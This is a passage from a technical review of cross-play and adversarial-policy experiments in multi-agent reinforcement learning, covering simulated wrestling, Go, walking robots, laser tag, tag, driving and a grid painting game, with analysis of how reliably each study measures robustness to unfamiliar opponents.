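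This affects how much we can learn from the matches between seeds. If a new keeper produces nearly the same activity in the kicker's network as the old one, the kicker has faced little that is unfamiliar, so a small drop would be unsurprising. The same applies to the ants, which Bansal and colleagues suspected of behaving too similarly from run to run. The humanoid wrestlers faced opponents that were different, so their matches are the better test of coupling, but there were only three of them.

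The random opponent was nearly as unfamiliar to the victims as the adversary was, but it almost never won in Sumo or You Shall Not Pass. Gleave and colleagues argue that unfamiliarity alone can't explain the adversaries' success. Of the many strange things an opponent could do, the adversaries had learned particular ones that led the victim to make losing moves.

### Unfamiliar opponents and optimised opponents

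In You Shall Not Pass, the runner failed when the researchers replaced the blocker with a policy they had searched for specifically to beat that runner. They kept the best of five attempts and did not test another blocker from the same training program. The result therefore doesn't show that agents trained in pairs fail whenever their opponent is replaced.

An ordinary replacement opponent has never played against the victim. The victim's average score against several such opponents estimates how it would do against whatever the training program usually produces, while its score against an adversary trained to beat it estimates how badly it could do against the worst possible opponent. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations (2020)* used ordinary replacements in simulated locomotion, swapping adversaries between seeds so that each agent faced adversaries that had learned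 to disrupt a different agent. Failure in that test is evidence that an agent is coupled to its own training opponents. The runner's defeat does not provide that evidence, because its opponent was trained against it.

*Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) describes the victims as strong on average against normal and random opponents but extremely poor in the worst case. This overstates the average performance of some kickers and wrestlers, but the distinction between average and worst case is sound. The runner could be free of coupling and still easy to exploit, although one released pair is not enough to tell whether it was free of coupling.

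More seeds might not have exposed the runner's weakness. The original rewards encouraged blockers from every seed to stay on their feet, so a test with fifty seeds could easily contain no blocker that won by lying down. Runners from all fifty might then share the weakness without any drop in cross-play performance. Gleave and colleagues make a related point that self-play may settle where neither player can improve by small changes. Their adversaries started from random networks and could find strategies far from those of the victim's usual opponents.

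An adversary is closely fitted to its victim and may be a poor player in general. The masked runner beat the adversary 99% of the time. In a later project on Go, an adversary defeated a version of KataGo, a program that can beat top professionals. *Human games*, published by the AI safety research organisation FAR AI, reports that a novice on the team then beat the adversary convincingly. The adversary also transferred poorly to other versions of KataGo. Such an opponent is very good at exposing one victim's mistakes, but it would be a bad measure of general skill because most competent players would beat it.

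Training the victim against its adversary fixes a known weakness more reliably than it prevents new ones. When Gleave and colleagues trained the runner further against the adversary alone, the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%, but the runner overfit to that opponent and lost its ability to play against the ordinary blocker. Alternating at random between the two opponents worked better, because the runner stayed robust to the adversary and the ordinary blocker's win rate rose by only about nine points, to 57%.

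New adversaries trained against the improved runners won at least as often as the first one had. According to the talk, one new adversary won 88% of the time against its retrained victim and 76% against the original runner. It lay on the ground and tripped the runner, whereas the first adversary had won without touching it. The extra training had apparently stopped the runner from falling over when it saw an unfamiliar opponent, so beating it now took physical contact. That is a real improvement, even though newly trained adversaries didn't win any less often.

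Repeated adversarial training did not fully protect the victim in Go either. FAR AI's *Iterated adversarial training* describes nine rounds in which the victim and the adversary trained in turn. A newly trained adversary still won 81% of games when the victim used 512 steps of look-ahead search per move, but only 4% when the victim used 4,096.

A policy can thus show a small cross-play drop and still lose most of its games to an opponent trained against it. The drop can also be small because the agents lack skill, as with kickers that miss against a motionless keeper, or because the runs produced agents too similar to test each other. For the MuJoCo agents, even the small drop is poorly documented, and the best-documented weakness is in a runner that never played against a blocker from another seed.

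## Swapping adversaries between runs in simulated locomotion

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues trained simulated walking robots alongside adversaries that disturbed their movements, then swapped the adversaries between seeds, a kind of test never run on the MuJoCo runner. Walkers trained with one adversary did well against it but far worse against adversaries from other seeds, while walkers trained with three still did well after the swap. A drop is easier to interpret here than in laser tag or Sumo, although the researchers published few numbers for it.

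### The game between walker and adversary

Engineers often train robot controllers in simulation, but a controller that relies on the simulator's exact physics may fail on a real robot. One remedy is to train it against a second policy that disturbs it, in the hope that a controller that can handle the worst disturbances will also handle errors in the simulator.

The experiments used the one-legged Hopper, the Half-Cheetah, which has a front and a back leg, and the four-legged Ant. At each time step, the walker sends every joint a command between −1 and 1. The adversary receives the same observations and adds a value between −0.25 and 0.25 to each command. The program limits the two separately because, if it limited only their sum, a walker could cancel some of the disturbance by keeping its commands at the limit.

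The adversary's reward is the negative of the walker's, so the game is exactly zero-sum. The training problem is

max_θ min_φ E[ Σ_t γᵗ r(s_t, a_t + b_t) ],

where θ and φ are the adjustable numbers in the walker's and the adversary's networks, s_t is the state at step t, a_t and b_t are their commands, and r is the walker's reward. The factor γ = 0.995 makes later rewards count slightly less. Both policies learn with PPO.

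In the other version of the training, each run has three or five adversaries, which start from different random networks. The program picks one at random for each episode. This resembles the policy pools in Sumo, except that only one side has several policies. The total practice stays the same, so each of three adversaries gets about a third as much as a single adversary would.

### What happened after the swaps

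Vinitsky and colleagues published one cross-play matrix for walkers trained with a single adversary and one for walkers trained with three. Each cell is the walker's average total reward over 20 trials. In the three-adversary matrix, each cell also averages over all the adversaries from one seed. Neither the caption nor the text specifies which simulated body the walkers had. The text also omits the diagonal and off-diagonal means, so it gives no percentage drop to compare with the laser-tag losses.

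According to the text, every walker trained with one adversary scored well against it but had "extremely sub-par performance" against an adversary from any other seed. The walkers trained with three were "generally robust" whichever adversaries they faced. An earlier workshop version of the paper has the same pair of matrices but makes a weaker claim, that these walkers are significantly more robust "on average", so some pairings could still be bad. With 20 trials, a cell's standard error is about 22% of the standard deviation across trials. That is precise enough to detect a large drop across many cells, but perhaps not to rank individual pairs.

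The average can fall because the roles are asymmetric, and each cell contains only the walker's reward, so the laser-tag problem of summed scores doesn't arise. Because the game is zero-sum, the walker's loss in a swap equals the unfamiliar adversary's gain over the old one, and the average drop is a lower bound on the average NashConv of the original pairs.

Differences in adversary strength between runs are unlikely to explain the performance drop, because adversaries that did little harm to the walkers they trained with did a lot of harm to walkers from other runs.

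These adversaries had never trained against the walkers they defeated, unlike the ones that Gleave and colleagues trained against frozen victims. Yet they did more damage than each walker's own adversary, which had trained against it for the whole run. The walker's own adversary had therefore missed an available attack. *Keep on Going* (2025), a study of humanoid robots, describes this as a general danger of zero-sum training: the attacker may stop improving, and the victim then over-fits to a weak attacker. Like the keepers in the penalty example, the walker was apparently the last to adapt in every run.

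### Leaning into the wind

To explain the failure, Vinitsky and colleagues imagine a robot learning to walk east while an adversary produces wind from the north or the south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to push north against it. It then does badly in a south wind and may become unstable even in still air.

The same thing can happen with the real adversaries, which changed joint commands. Suppose the best command for a joint at some moment is 0.4, and the adversary always subtracts 0.25. The walker learns to send 0.65 so that the joint receives 0.4. If an adversary from another seed adds 0.25 instead, the joint receives 0.9, which is off by 0.5. That is twice the error either adversary could cause in a walker that had learned no correction.

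Making the adversary's actions random doesn't solve the problem. The usual random policy draws a new action from a bell curve at every step. If the curve is narrow, the wind is still predictable, and if it is wide, the gusts mostly cancel. A wind that pushes one unit north or south at random at each of 100 steps typically adds up to about 10 units, whereas a steady wind adds up to 100. The robot needs to prepare for a strong wind that keeps one direction for the whole walk, without knowing that direction in advance. A single adversary of the usual kind cannot represent that uncertainty, but a group of adversaries can, because the program draws one per episode.

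An example with invented scores shows how this relates to equilibrium. Suppose the robot gets 10 points for leaning into the wind, 0 for leaning the wrong way and 7 for walking carefully upright. If the wind always comes from one side, the robot does best by leaning into it. But the adversary then does better by switching sides, and the robot by leaning the other way, so no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. If a coin toss decides the wind's direction, leaning averages 5 and careful walking gets 7, so careful walking and the coin toss form an equilibrium. The careful robot scores 7 whichever adversary it faces, while the leaning robot scores 10 in training but 0 when a swap reverses the wind.

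Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, had already proved that such games may have no equilibrium in fixed policies. In their example, an agent chooses a number a between −1 and 1, an adversary chooses b in the same range, and the agent's reward is the square of (1 − α)a + αb. With α = 0.25, an agent that always plays 1 can be held to (0.75 − 0.25)² = 0.25. An agent that tosses a coin between −1 and 1 averages

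0.75² + 0.25²b²,

which is never below 0.5625. However, it is the agent that has to be unpredictable here. The adversary's best choice is simply b = 0, so adding more adversaries would not help. Vinitsky and colleagues use this result to motivate their method, but the method puts a mixture on the adversary's side only, so it suits games like the wind example better than this one.

Later measurements give little support to the idea that these walkers become unstable once the disturbance stops. Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, trained similar walkers and tested them undisturbed. Hoppers trained with one adversary scored 0.79 on a normalised scale where higher is better, and those trained with none scored 0.78. The adversaries in this study pushed on points of the body instead of changing the commands, so the comparison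 with the swapped walkers is indirect.

### Were the three adversaries simply weaker?

Weak adversaries could also explain the good results in the three-adversary matrix. This is a serious possibility because each adversary had only a third of the practice. Playing the walkers trained with three adversaries against the single adversaries from the other matrix would have tested this directly, but Vinitsky and colleagues don't report those matches. They acknowledge the objection and answer it with tests that changed the physics and used no adversary.

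They trained ten seeds with each method and tested the walkers in eight conditions held out from tuning. Each condition set some surfaces, such as the floor, thigh or foot, to the highest friction in a set range and the rest to the lowest. The table gives the average reward over the eight conditions. The last column shows domain randomisation, which trains a walker under randomly varied physics instead of against an adversary.

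| Body | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Hoppers trained with the three adversaries scored more than three times as much as Hoppers trained with none, so the adversaries must have done enough to improve what the Hoppers learned.

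The gains for the other bodies were small. Compared with a single adversary, three raised the average by 7% for Half-Cheetah and 2% for Ant, and five were no better than one for Ant. Nobody has said which body the swap matrices show, so the Hopper result may concern a different one. If the matrices came from Ant, the physics tests would be weak evidence against the objection.

The Hopper average also combines two very different sets of results. In five conditions, walkers trained with three adversaries averaged about 2,190, compared with 1,170 for one adversary and 420 for none. If the printed standard deviations describe variation between seeds, the gap between three adversaries and one is about three to four times its standard error in each of these conditions. In the other three conditions, the averages were about 600 with three adversaries, 500 with one and 560 with none, so training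 with several adversaries hardly helped. Scores within each group of conditions are nearly identical, which suggests that there are effectively closer to two distinct conditions than eight.

Changing the physics tests robustness to adversaries only indirectly. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that their adversaries, which add to joint commands, probably cannot imitate large changes in friction or mass. A walker might therefore cope with a slippery floor but lose to a particular adversary, or the reverse.

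Dong and colleagues tested this more directly. They froze each walker and trained new adversaries against it from ten seeds. They ran everything once with PPO and once with TRPO, an older, related algorithm, and used groups of ten adversaries. The table gives the walkers' normalised scores against the new adversaries.

| Body and algorithm | Trained with one | Trained with ten, drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
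| Hopper, TRPO | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Half-Cheetah, TRPO | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Walker2d, TRPO | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Hopper, PPO | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Half-Cheetah, PPO | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 0.51 | 0.53 |

(Walker2d is a two-legged body.) The group helped Hopper with TRPO, but with PPO, which Vinitsky and colleagues had used, the single adversary produced a much better Hopper. The other differences are small. This is not a close replication, because the adversaries had a different kind of control and training lasted only 500 rounds of 4,000 steps, compared with 700 rounds of 100,000. With so little practice shared among them, the ten adversaries may have learned very little. Still, the results make it hard to sustain a general claim that groups of adversaries produce robust walkers.

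More recent work tests against many more opponents, which takes a lot of computation. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) used about 8,300 processor-hours per body to evaluate six training methods against a full set of learned adversaries. Vinitsky and colleagues estimated about 22,000 processor-hours for all their main experiments, including training.

### Comparison with randomised physics

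Domain randomisation needs no adversary. For each training episode, the program multiplies the friction and the mass of the torso by random factors from ranges the designer chose. Vinitsky and colleagues gave domain randomisation an advantage by using the same ranges they used to tune the other methods.

For Hopper, domain randomisation averaged only slightly more than training with three adversaries (1,636 against 1,598), but its results were far more even, ranging from 1,560 to 1,710 across all conditions. Training with three adversaries scored higher in five conditions, but barely a third as much in the other three. Domain randomisation was clearly the better method for Hopper's worst-case performance, which is the usual reason to train against an adversary.

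Domain randomisation failed badly for Half-Cheetah, scoring 3,656 when walkers with no special training scored 5,592. The walker had learned to do well at very low friction at the expense of everything else. When Vinitsky and colleagues moved the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, domain randomisation became the most robust method for this body too. They conclude that it works well but depends on a careful choice of ranges, which training with adversaries doesn't require. Training with adversaries does require other choices, such as how strong a disturbance to allow and how many adversaries to train. For Hopper, the held-out score rose as the number of adversaries increased to three, then generally declined as it increased to eleven. The researchers had expected diminishing returns because each added adversary leaves less practice for the rest, but they didn't establish that this was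 the cause.

### Why several adversaries might help

Vinitsky and colleagues write that they lack "a compelling theoretical understanding" of why several adversaries help. They suggest that the group may approximate the mixture an equilibrium requires, as in the wind example, or that a larger group may be more likely to include a strong adversary.

Any benefit from adding adversaries has to come from the way imperfect policies learn, because the training problem itself gives no reason to expect one. If every adversary found the most damaging response to the walker, they would all do equal damage, and their average would equal the damage from one. Dong and colleagues prove that adding adversaries also leaves the ideal solution unchanged when the walker is judged by the worst adversary in its group.

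Dong and colleagues favour the explanation based on strength. A single adversary improves by small steps and can get stuck, whereas several random starts give more chances of finding a strong attack. If each start had a 10% chance, three would have a 27% chance of finding at least one, and ten would have a 65% chance. But a walker that draws evenly from ten adversaries meets the strongest in only a tenth of its episodes. Dong and colleagues therefore trained walkers only against the three most damaging of ten adversaries at any time. Against newly trained adversaries, Half-Cheetah's score rose from 0.24 to 0.52 with TRPO and from 0.28 to 0.51 with PPO. Hopper's rose to 0.84 and 0.87 respectively, although training against a single adversary with PPO had already achieved 0.88.

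These results suggest that strong opposition matters, but they don't rule out a benefit from uncertainty, since the walker still faced three adversaries. Vinitsky and colleagues propose giving a single adversary a random input, which could separate the two explanations. If the program drew one random number per episode, the adversary could learn to blow from the north in some episodes and from the south in others. If walkers trained this way also performed well against adversaries from other runs, uncertainty about the opponent would be enough to explain the benefit.

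## Later tests in laser tag, tag and driving

The locomotion swaps changed only the adversary between training and testing, while later experiments also changed the maze, the teammate, the surrounding traffic or the training code. Ordinary chasers in a game of tag did much worse with an unfamiliar teammate or against an unfamiliar runner, but simulated drivers did as well in traffic from another training run as in traffic from their own. A 2023 laser-tag tournament ranked training methods on new mazes, but its scores can't be used to measure how much an agent's performance drops when its opponent comes from a different run.

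### Zero-sum laser tag in unfamiliar mazes

*MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) used a version of laser tag in which a tag gives the shooter one point, takes one from the victim and ends the episode. If time runs out first, both players get nothing. Two agents therefore can't both gain by trading tags, as they could in the 2017 game. An agent can turn, step forward, fire or stay still, and it sees only the 5-by-5 block of cells in front of it. The training program generates square mazes between 5 and 15 cells wide, fills up to half of each with walls and places the agents at random.

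MAESTRO, the training method, chooses the opponent and the maze together. The opponents are frozen earlier copies of the agent, and each copy has its own list of up to 1,000 mazes in which the agent has the most to gain. The measure of what it has to gain is regret, the best possible score against that opponent in that maze minus the agent's own score. Nobody knows the best possible score, so the program substitutes the highest score recorded in that maze and subtracts the agent's own forecast of how it will do. Training then repeats these steps:

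1. Pick the opponent whose list contains the maze with the highest estimated regret. The other copies keep a small probability, so with five copies the favourite plays 92% of the time and each of the others 2%.
2. Half of the time, draw a maze from that opponent's list and train on it.
3. The other half, generate a new maze, play it only to estimate the regret, and add it to the list if the estimate is high enough.
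4. From time to time, freeze a copy of the agent and add it to the opponents.

Choosing the opponent and the environment separately can miss the hardest combinations. An opponent that attacks head-on may be most dangerous in an empty room, while a defensive one may be hardest to beat in winding corridors. In an example from Samvelyan and colleagues with three opponents and four mazes, the maze and the opponent with the highest average regrets have a regret of 0.4 together, but another pair has 0.6. In their experiments, agents became weaker when the program picked opponents at random or by win rate instead.

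They also prove that if training reaches an equilibrium, the agent plays an equilibrium strategy for a game in which its opponent knows the maze in advance. Whether training reaches an equilibrium is an open question.

The six rival methods combined two ways of choosing mazes (at random, or by regret, ignoring the opponent) with three ways of choosing opponents (the latest version, a random past version, or the past versions hardest to beat). Samvelyan and colleagues trained ten seeds with each method. For each pair of methods, every seed of one played every seed of the other five times on each of 13 hand-designed mazes that neither had seen, making 6,500 episodes per pair. The methods that trained against the latest version led early, but by the end MAESTRO had the highest average return.

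This tournament ranks the methods but doesn't measure a cross-play drop. Every match is between different methods, so there is no score from a co-trained pair to compare with. Playing the ten MAESTRO seeds against one another wouldn't reveal a drop either, because the mean score is fixed in a symmetric zero-sum game. The ranking also depends on which methods took part, since an agent that is good at beating one style of play will rank higher if more of its rivals use that style. The six rivals here were closely related methods.

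Samvelyan and colleagues also trained specialists on four of the test mazes, one maze per specialist, with as many updates as MAESTRO had. The MAESTRO agents had never seen those mazes, but on average they beat the specialists. The specialists may have lost because each had fitted its play to the opponents it met in training. But they could also have been weak players in general, because a single maze provides less varied practice and an agent rewarded only for a tag may rarely succeed there while it is still learning.

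The study's second game, a two-car race, suggests that general skill was at least part of MAESTRO's advantage. On tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits, its cars beat those of all six rival methods and spent less time on the grass. Staying on the track depends mostly on driving skill, although an opponent can push a car off.

A good tournament average can also hide weaknesses in particular situations. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes the laser-tag results for each maze, describes a search for such weaknesses in simulated football. The search varied the starting positions and found many from which a strong pre-trained agent did worse than other policies would have.

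### A new teammate or a new runner in Tag

In Tag, two chasers try to catch a runner among two obstacles, and both chasers score whenever either touches the runner. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) trained a runner first, froze it and then trained pairs of chasers against it. Each chaser has both a partner and an opponent, so the researchers could change either one.

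They trained 30 pairs of chasers as independent learners with ordinary PPO and 30 more with a new method described below. They then paired chasers from all 60 runs in a 60-by-60 matrix and played 100 episodes for each cell. They filled in the matrix twice, once with the runner from training and once with a runner the chasers had never played against.

The ordinary chasers did well with their own teammates against the familiar runner. Their scores fell sharply when they were paired with a teammate from another training run. Qu and colleagues describe the drop against the new runner as drastic, and they plot both drops but don't give their sizes in the text. Chasers trained with the new method scored slightly lower in training but lost almost nothing in cross-play.

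On the diagonal of the second matrix, the original teammates face a new runner, which isolates the runner's effect. In the other cells, both the teammate and the runner are unfamiliar. A drop on the diagonal could still mean only that the new runner was better at escaping. The scores of the chasers trained with the new method help check this, because a runner that was much harder for everyone to catch should have lowered those scores too. But the test used only one new runner, and another might have exposed different weaknesses.

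Qu and colleagues attribute much of the ordinary chasers' trouble to free-riding, in which one player leaves most of the work to the other. They illustrate it with a small game. Each of two players either works, at a cost of 0.4, or idles. If at least one works, both get 1. One worker and one idler form an equilibrium, because the idler already gets the maximum and the worker would fall from 0.6 to 0 by stopping. Suppose the first player learns to work in run 1 and the second player learns to work in run 2. The pairs' total scores are then:

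| | Second player from run 1 (idles) | Second player from run 2 (works) |
|---|---|---|
| First player from run 1 (works) | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| First player from run 2 (idles) | 0 | 1.6 |

The diagonal mean is 1.6 and the mean of the other cells is 0.6, a loss of 62.5%. With many runs, the good and bad cells form a checkerboard, a pattern Qu and colleagues saw repeatedly among ordinary agents. If the first player had learned to work in every run, there would be no drop, even though any two players that had learned to idle would still fail together.

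The small2 matrix from the 2017 laser-tag experiments has a similar pattern. If the players who sought out their opponents were the first player in run 3 and the second player in every other run, then mixed pairs average 28.2 points with two seekers, 21.7 with one, and 6.8 with none. This grouping is based on the scores themselves, so it is only a suggestion, but it could explain why mixed pairs scored so differently depending on which run 3 player they included.

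Free-riding is a less certain explanation for Tag. Qu and colleagues define it as a difference between the two players' costs, and their description of Tag includes no cost for moving. A chaser might still do little because its teammate usually catches the runner anyway, leaving it little to learn from. But the two chasers could also have divided the work, with one driving the runner towards a corner where the other waits. A new pair would then do badly if both drove the runner or both waited, even though neither was free-riding. Records of how far each chaser moved and how often it caught the runner would help distinguish these explanations.

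The new method, strategically risk-averse policy optimization (SRPO), makes each agent prepare for a worse teammate than the one it has. If x is the agent's policy and y its teammate's, the agent tries to maximise

min_p [ U(x, p) + (1/τ)·KL(p, y) ],

where U is the agent's average score, p is an imagined replacement for the teammate, and KL measures how far p departs from y. A larger τ lets the imagined teammate behave more differently from the real one. In the small game, if the real teammate works 90% of the time, an idler averages 0.9 and a worker gets 0.6. With τ = 10, the formula values idling at only 0.23 and still values working at 0.6, so the agent works. Qu and colleagues prove that in two-player games of this kind, a large enough τ rules out every equilibrium with more than a given amount of free-riding. In practice a second network plays the imagined teammate, which roughly doubles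 the training time.

SRPO never varied the runner during training, yet its chasers also did better against a new one. Perhaps the ordinary pairs struggled against the new runner partly because each chaser relied on the other. Or an unreliable teammate may have forced SRPO's chasers into a wider range of positions, making them better at chasing in general.

A larger bonus for random actions had almost closed the cross-play gap in Hanabi, but it did not produce robust teamwork in Tag or in a small cooking game. The bonus may discourage arbitrary codes without giving an idle player enough reason to work.

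### Driving in traffic from another seed

In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) found almost no drop between seeds in simulated driving. Their method, NOMAD, starts with a policy that imitates human drivers in one city, then trains it on the map of another city, in traffic where every moving car uses the same policy. A car gains 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road. A further penalty discourages the policy from moving far from the original imitation. Driving is not zero-sum, because the cars have separate goals and a collision penalises both, so an unfamiliar partner could lower everyone's score.

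For each of three transfers between cities, Wang and colleagues trained five seeds and tested all 25 pairings at saved checkpoints. The table gives the success rate (how often a car reached its goal) at the checkpoint where co-trained policies did best. The last column gives the largest difference at any checkpoint, in either direction.

| Transfer | Same seed | Different seeds | Largest difference |
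|---|---|---|---|
| Boston to Singapore | 94.3% | 94.3% | 0.3 points |
| Singapore to Boston | 88.5% | 88.2% | 0.5 points |
| Singapore to Pittsburgh | 86.2% | 85.8% | 0.5 points |

Averaged over all checkpoints, the drop was below 0.2 percentage points for every transfer. A separate score for how closely the driving resembled human driving, typically around 0.75, never differed by more than 0.002. The 48 checkpoints came from only fifteen training runs, so they are far from 48 independent tests.

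Some seeds produced better policies than others. At one Singapore-to-Boston checkpoint, the success rate had a standard deviation of 8.9 points across seeds for co-trained policies and 5.5 points for mixed pairs. The second figure is 62% of the first, close to the 61% expected if each pair's score were the average of its two seeds' separate strengths. The ratio is similar at most checkpoints for the two transfers from Singapore. A strong seed paired with a weak one therefore seems to do about as well as their strengths predict, with no extra loss from having been trained separately.

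Wang and colleagues attribute this to the imitation policy. Every seed starts from it and is penalized for moving away from it, so the seeds are unlikely to develop different conventions. If this explanation is right, the result is better evidence about agents that share a starting policy than about self-play in general.

The road also provides conventions. Two cars that meet head-on are in a matching game, since both must keep left or both must keep right, but the maps include the direction of traffic. Before NOMAD's training, the policy from Singapore kept left in Boston and drove into oncoming cars. Afterwards, the cars kept right in the same test scene. Seeds that train on the same map can learn the same side of the road without any coordination between them.

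The test may also leave little room for a drop, because the scenes last only nine seconds and most failures don't involve other cars. After the Boston-to-Singapore transfer, cars failed in 7.7% of cases, mostly by running out of time. Only 0.7% of cases involved a collision with another vehicle. Even if unfamiliar traffic had doubled the collisions, the success rate would have fallen by less than one percentage point. Longer scenes with more merging and crossing would be a harder test.

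The trained driving policies depended on how other cars behaved. When Wang and colleagues replaced the surrounding traffic with recordings of human drivers, the success rate fell. They suggest the policy had learned to merge and yield in ways that relied on other cars responding, which recorded cars can't do. Cross-play between seeds doesn't reveal this reliance, because policies from every seed respond to other cars. But recorded traffic is an unusually harsh test, since a car that never reacts may hit even a careful driver.

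Wang and colleagues also trained five policies in Singapore without the imitation policy or the penalty. These reached their goals about 99% of the time but drove less like humans. The published cross-play tables cover only the policies trained with the imitation policy. Pairing the other five with one another would show, without any new training, whether the map alone is enough to prevent a drop.

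### Comparing separate implementations

A small drop between seeds is less reassuring if the resulting agents are too similar to test one another. In August 2026, Wolski and colleagues examined this by changing the training code as well as the seed, using one cooperative game, Yokai, and one training method, Other-Play. Hu and colleagues had introduced Other-Play, which randomly relabels things that are interchangeable under the rules, such as colours, so that agents can't rely on conventions based on arbitrary labels.

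Wolski and colleagues created 22 versions of the training program by varying details that a paper might leave open, including the type of memory in the network, the number of layers, the initial weights and the way the learning rate changes. They ran each version with eight seeds, which produced 176 policies. Half of the versions averaged less than 5 points with their own partners, and the researchers discarded them so that incompetent policies wouldn't distort the results. They then paired policies within and between the remaining eleven versions.

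| Pairing | Mean score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Different seeds, same version | 4.889 | 4.611 to 5.168 |
| Different versions | 4.849 | 4.755 to 4.943 |

Changing the version lowered the mean by only 0.04 points. They conclude that pairing seeds is a reasonable substitute for pairing implementations, at least for Other-Play. But the first interval is wide, and if the two estimates were independent, the data would also fit a loss of about 0.3 points, or 6%. Changing the seed alone had already lowered the mean by at least 0.11 points, since every version they kept averaged at least 5 with its own partners.

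One team made all of the versions and chose the differences in advance. Separate teams working from a written description might misread it, process the game's information differently or make mistakes that the first team didn't think to include. Wolski and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the result holds for other games or training methods.

It is even less certain that seeds of one program represent other programs when the agents are competitive. Other-Play is designed to stop runs from settling on different conventions, so agreement between its versions partly shows that the method works. Ordinary competitive self-play has no such mechanism, so implementation details can matter a great deal, as the size of the bonus for random actions did in Hanabi. A small gap in Yokai is therefore no reason to assume that five seeds of one laser-tag program represent everything other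 laser-tag programs would produce.

The experimental design carries over better than the result. Researchers could test each policy against a wider range of opponents by using competitive agents from several versions of a program, then compare the scores within and between versions for each role. In symmetric zero-sum games, they would again have to look at individual pairings instead of averages.

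Removing weak agents would also require a different method. Wolski and colleagues could identify them by each version's score with its own partners, because cooperative agents that play badly together score badly. In a symmetric zero-sum game, a weak policy wins half its games against a copy of itself, as a strong one does. Researchers would need outside opponents to find the weak agents, and would need to choose those opponents before seeing the cross-play results. Otherwise they might discard the agents that reveal a drop.

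## Over-fitting that training scores do not show

Two agents that learn together can keep splitting their games evenly while both get worse against other opponents. Singh (2026) reports such a case in a small grid game, *Territory Paint Wars*. Between episodes 8,000 and 12,000 of training, one agent's win rate against an opponent that moved at random fell from 73.5% to 21.6%, but it still won about half its games against its training partner. The fall is too large to be scoring noise, but Singh measured it in only one run and drew some conclusions from it that don't hold.

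### A collapse behind a steady 50%

In Territory Paint Wars, released in April 2026, two agents called Pink and Green move at the same time on a 10-by-10 board, and each paints the tile it stands on. An agent can lock its tile instead of moving, so the opponent can never repaint it. After 250 steps, the agent with more tiles wins. The starting positions mirror each other, so neither colour has an advantage. Each agent has its own network, and both learn at the same time with PPO.

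An earlier version of the program won only 26.8% of games against the random player after 84,000 episodes. Singh traced this to five mistakes, one of which rewarded an agent again at every step for all the tiles it had locked so far. The agent whose win rate rose to 73.5% and then collapsed came from the corrected program.

A win rate between two learners measures only their relative strength. If Pink finds a way to beat Green, its win rate rises until Green learns to counter it. After many such rounds, both may play in ways that work only against each other, while their average win rates stay near 50%. The averages would be the same if both were improving, or if neither had learned anything, since two random players split their games evenly.

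*SPIRAL* (2025) studied language models trained on simple games. At three points in training, a self-play model won between 50.9% and 52.3% of games against its own version from 16 training steps earlier. Another model, trained by the same method on three games, raised its average win rate against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from 18.7% to 59.5%. Only scores against outside opponents such as Gemini can establish continued learning, though *SPIRAL* also presents the steady 50–52% as a sign of it.

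The balance lasts only while both agents can respond to each other. *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in Kuhn poker, a three-card game, in which one player had to check and fold every hand. That player lost 0.228 per hand to an opponent frozen at an equilibrium strategy, and 0.926 to one that kept learning and came to bet every time. If the first player had been free to call those bets, the opponent would have had to change again, and the loss might have been smaller.

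### A variant that won almost every training game

Singh also trained variants of the final program, each with one correction removed. One variant received unscaled inputs, so its inputs included both the number of steps remaining, which could be as large as 250, and board positions from 0 to 9. By episode 8,400 Pink was winning 97–100% of its recent training games, but after 12,000 episodes it won only 12.6% of its games against the random player.

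Singh calls this the same failure as the first collapse, only faster. But the explanation for the first collapse was that both agents adapted equally and stayed balanced, and here Green was losing nearly every game. Green may have learned to play so badly that Pink learned little from playing against it. Pink would then have over-fitted to a weak opponent, and a training score near 100% is a visible warning of that.

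This variant also kept Singh's remedy for over-fitting, having Green move at random in 20% of episodes, but the remedy did not protect it. If the average over the last 100 games includes those episodes, about 20 of the games were against random moves, and a 97% win rate means that Pink won at least 17 of the 20. Pink must then have lost that ability by episode 12,000 despite continued practice. If the average leaves those episodes out, Pink may never have learned to beat the random player.

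The 12.6% may also have a simpler cause, a mismatch in input scaling between training and testing. Singh's published instructions test every variant with the same script and list no setting for unscaled inputs. If that script scales the inputs, as the main program does, the network received numbers unlike any it had trained on, and the 12.6% is not evidence of over-fitting. Running the test with raw inputs would show whether scaling was the cause.

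### Was the collapsed pair at equilibrium?

If wins and losses are the payoffs, the collapsed pair cannot be the Nash equilibrium between two narrowly specialised policies that Singh describes. An equilibrium policy in a symmetric zero-sum game averages at least 50% against any opponent, counting a tie as half a win. *Student of Games* (2021), a paper on a general game-playing program, calls this property "perfect defence". Pink won 21.6% of its games against a random player, and ties are too rare in this game to make up the difference.

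Green won about half its games against Pink, but it could have won more than three quarters by moving at random. The pair's NashConv, measured in win rate, was therefore at least about 0.27.

The training rewards might still rescue the claim, because the agents were not simply maximising wins. At each step an agent received

r = 0.1·(net change in its tiles) + 0.5·(tiles newly locked) + (±1 for the result, at the last step only).

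The rewards for the game's result cancel between the two players, as do those for repainting a tile, where one agent gains 0.1 and the other loses 0.1. But when an agent paints a neutral tile or locks a tile, it gains reward and the other agent loses none, so the training game is not zero-sum and the 50% guarantee no longer applies. Two agents could in principle be at equilibrium in these rewards and still be poor at winning. Before discounting, five extra locks are worth 2.5 points, more than the 2-point difference between a win and a loss.

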